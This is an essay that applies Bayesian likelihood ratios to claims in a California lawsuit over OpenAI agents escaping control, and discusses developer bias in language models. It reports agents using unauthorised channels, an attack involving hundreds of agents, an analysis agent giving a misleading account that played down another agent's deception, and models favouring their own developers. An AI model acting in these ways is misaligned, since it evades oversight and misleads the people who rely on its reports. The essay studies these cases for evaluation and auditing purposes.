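| Assertion | t | f | t/f | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
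| Over 80 losses of control | 0.70–0.95 | 0.01–0.05 | 14–95 | 10% | 61–91% |
| Staff ignored the signs | 0.80–0.95 | 0.30–0.60 | 1.3–3.2 | 30% | 36–58% |

In the first row, f is low because the state says it got the number from OpenAI, which could immediately expose a made-up number. In the second row, f is high because "ignored or missed" lets the state make the allegation even if everyone at OpenAI just overlooked the signs.

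The same plaintiff made both allegations in the same document, so a single grade for the source could not have produced such different results. Most of the difference comes from the fourth step, checking. If a model skipped that step and gave the count of 80 the same f as the claim about ignored signs, the probability would rise from 10% to only between 11% and 26%.

The first step matters most for the claim about ignored signs. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI said in a conference presentation that its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May. According to the complaint, OpenAI also says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. So OpenAI very likely at least missed something. A model that did not distinguish missing signs from ignoring them would give nearly the same probability to the more serious accusation, that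 OpenAI ignored them.

The state's hostility has a larger effect on the contested claim that staff ignored the signs than on the claim of more than 80 losses of control. Suppose a neutral regulator would be half as likely as the state to make each allegation if it were false. If the allegations came from that regulator, the probability that staff ignored the signs would be 53–73% instead of 36–58%. The probability of more than 80 losses of control would rise less, from 61–91% to 76–95%, because the threat of exposure already makes the state unlikely to allege this if it were false.

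OpenAI's reply raises the estimates slightly. In the statement Boone quotes, spokesperson Drew Pusateri lists the company's new safeguards and reports but does not dispute the number 80. As in the battery example, the lack of a specific denial counts somewhat against the company, although lawyers often tell clients to say little. If this silence is 1.5 times as likely when the number is right as when it is wrong, the range rises from 61–91% to 70–94%.

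If OpenAI denied the number outright in a document for investors, the model should give that denial more weight than usual. Insurance Journal describes OpenAI as heading for a stock market flotation, and investors can sue a company that misleads them.

### The same claim from someone else

The next table compares different sources making the same claim of more than 80 losses of control. The starting probability is 10%, and the state's figures come from the middle of the earlier ranges.

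| Source | t | f | t/f | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in its complaint | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 82% |
| A rival AI company | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 | 31% |
| An anonymous account | 0.02 | 0.015 | 1.3 | 13% |
| OpenAI itself | 0.30 | 0.001 | 300 | 97% |

The rival is as hostile to OpenAI as the state is, and it has plenty of money to lose in a libel suit, which gives it a reason to check its claim. But it probably has no access to OpenAI's records, so its claim is much weaker evidence than the state's. If the rival published a leaked document or named a former OpenAI employee as its source, its claim would be stronger evidence, and the model would then need to examine the document or the employee's motives.

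The anonymous account might belong to an OpenAI engineer who can see the incident log, or to someone who misread a headline. Its claim is still a reason to search for more evidence.

OpenAI's t is only 0.30 because companies rarely publish embarrassing totals. If it does publish one, there is little reason to doubt it, except that the true number could be higher. Its reassurances deserve much less belief. Suppose OpenAI announces that its monitoring now works. If it would make this announcement 90% of the time when the claim is true and 45% of the time when it is false, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of only 2.

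### When the defendant made the model

A user might ask about this lawsuit in ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, or in Claude, Gemini or Grok, whose developers compete with OpenAI. Elon Musk, who founded Grok's developer, xAI, has sued OpenAI. A model's developer chose its training and may write instructions that the user can't see, although the model has no shares in the company.

Some measurements suggest that this concern is justified. *DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) tested models from five companies for manipulative behaviour and found that some favoured their developers' products. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr et al., 2025) reports results from about 20,000 queries to four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly paired good qualities with their own names, companies and chief executives. They also showed this preference when judging job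 candidates and proposals for security software.

That preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used the models through APIs, where the models often did not recognise which model they were. When they told a model that it was a competitor's model, it favoured the competitor. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by not telling the model who made it when asking it to weigh evidence. However, these experiments measured associations and ratings, not whether a model discounts a lawsuit against its maker.

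The Hugging Face investigation is a closer example. METR and Redwood Research had too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt estimates that Sol was also responsible for about 5% of the incident's activity. In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion, the investigators describe an analysis agent whose "substantially misleading" account failed to make clear that another agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

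The investigators found no specific evidence that either agent had intentionally played down the deception. The example also can't show favouritism without a comparison, because GPT-5.6 might be just as lenient towards agents built on Claude, and Claude might be just as lenient towards these agents. Testing for favouritism would require giving several developers' models the same records with the names changed.

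A similar test for the lawsuit could replace OpenAI with another developer throughout the complaint, the reply and the investigators' findings, then ask the model for the same probabilities. If ChatGPT gave "staff ignored the signs" a 35% chance for OpenAI and 55% for Google, the 20-point gap would be evidence of bias. The incident is famous enough that a model may recognise it even with the names changed, so a tester would probably need an invented incident as well.

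Users can't easily run such tests, but they can ask models from two competing developers and see where the answers differ. If ChatGPT's answer supports the state on some point, or Grok's answer supports OpenAI, the interest of the model's own developer can't explain it.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' published instructions include some guidance on bias but little on accountability. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok in its published prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to look for sources representing all parties when it analysed current events or disputed claims.

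The word "subjective" limits the instruction to opinions. Under a literal reading, Grok should discount an editorial that calls OpenAI reckless, but has no special reason to doubt a report that 700 agents took part in an attack. A model that applied the instruction to everything in the media would discount the report too. The instruction also treats all media alike, so it doesn't help Grok decide whether an outlet is hostile to the party in question or what the outlet would lose by printing a falsehood.

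An earlier instruction was much worse. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line, and a co-founder said an employee had added it without approval. The instruction favoured the developer's owner by filtering out hostile sources. While it was in place, even a well-documented accusation might have had no effect on Grok's answer.

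Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses the conflict of interest by asking Claude to assess Anthropic's conduct as candidly as it would anyone else's. It also asks Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, asks for an objective point of view and reliable evidence. These instructions don't explain how to treat a generally reliable source that wants to damage the party it describes. They also show only what the developers asked for, so outsiders still have to test whether the models comply.

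In the California case, a short instruction could have the model identify what each source gains, what it risks if the particular claim is false, and whether it was in a position to know. The same instruction should apply when the target is the model's own developer.

### False precision

One objection to this procedure is that its numbers are made up. Nobody knows whether f for the count of 80 is 0.01, 0.05 or something outside that range. A probability of "61–91%" looks like a measurement, so readers may trust it more than the word "probably". Language models have the same weakness. Pradhan and Goley found that impossible statistics influenced them almost as much as valid ones, so a model could invent a range in one step and treat it as evidence in the next.

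The 10% starting probability is also a guess. It assumes that a total above 80 was fairly surprising but not extraordinary for a company that had disclosed 27 incidents. Someone who started at 2% would end up between 22% and 66%, and could no longer say that the claim was more likely true than false.

The usual reply is that a model still guesses when it leaves out the numbers. A model that calls the complaint "credible" has also assumed something about how often the state would make a false claim, but nobody can see or dispute that assumption. If the model gives explicit ranges, a critic can argue that f should be 0.2 because the state might have misunderstood OpenAI's letter, and then calculate the effect. With t at 0.8, that change would cut the ratio from 40 to 4 and the probability from 82% to 31%.

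This reply justifies using the numbers to find out which assumptions matter, but not presenting them to users as findings. The model could tell the user that OpenAI admits the break-in, that the state says OpenAI also admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times, and that nobody has yet shown publicly whether staff ignored the warning signs. If the user asks how confident the model is, it can give the ranges and explain that they are rough judgements.
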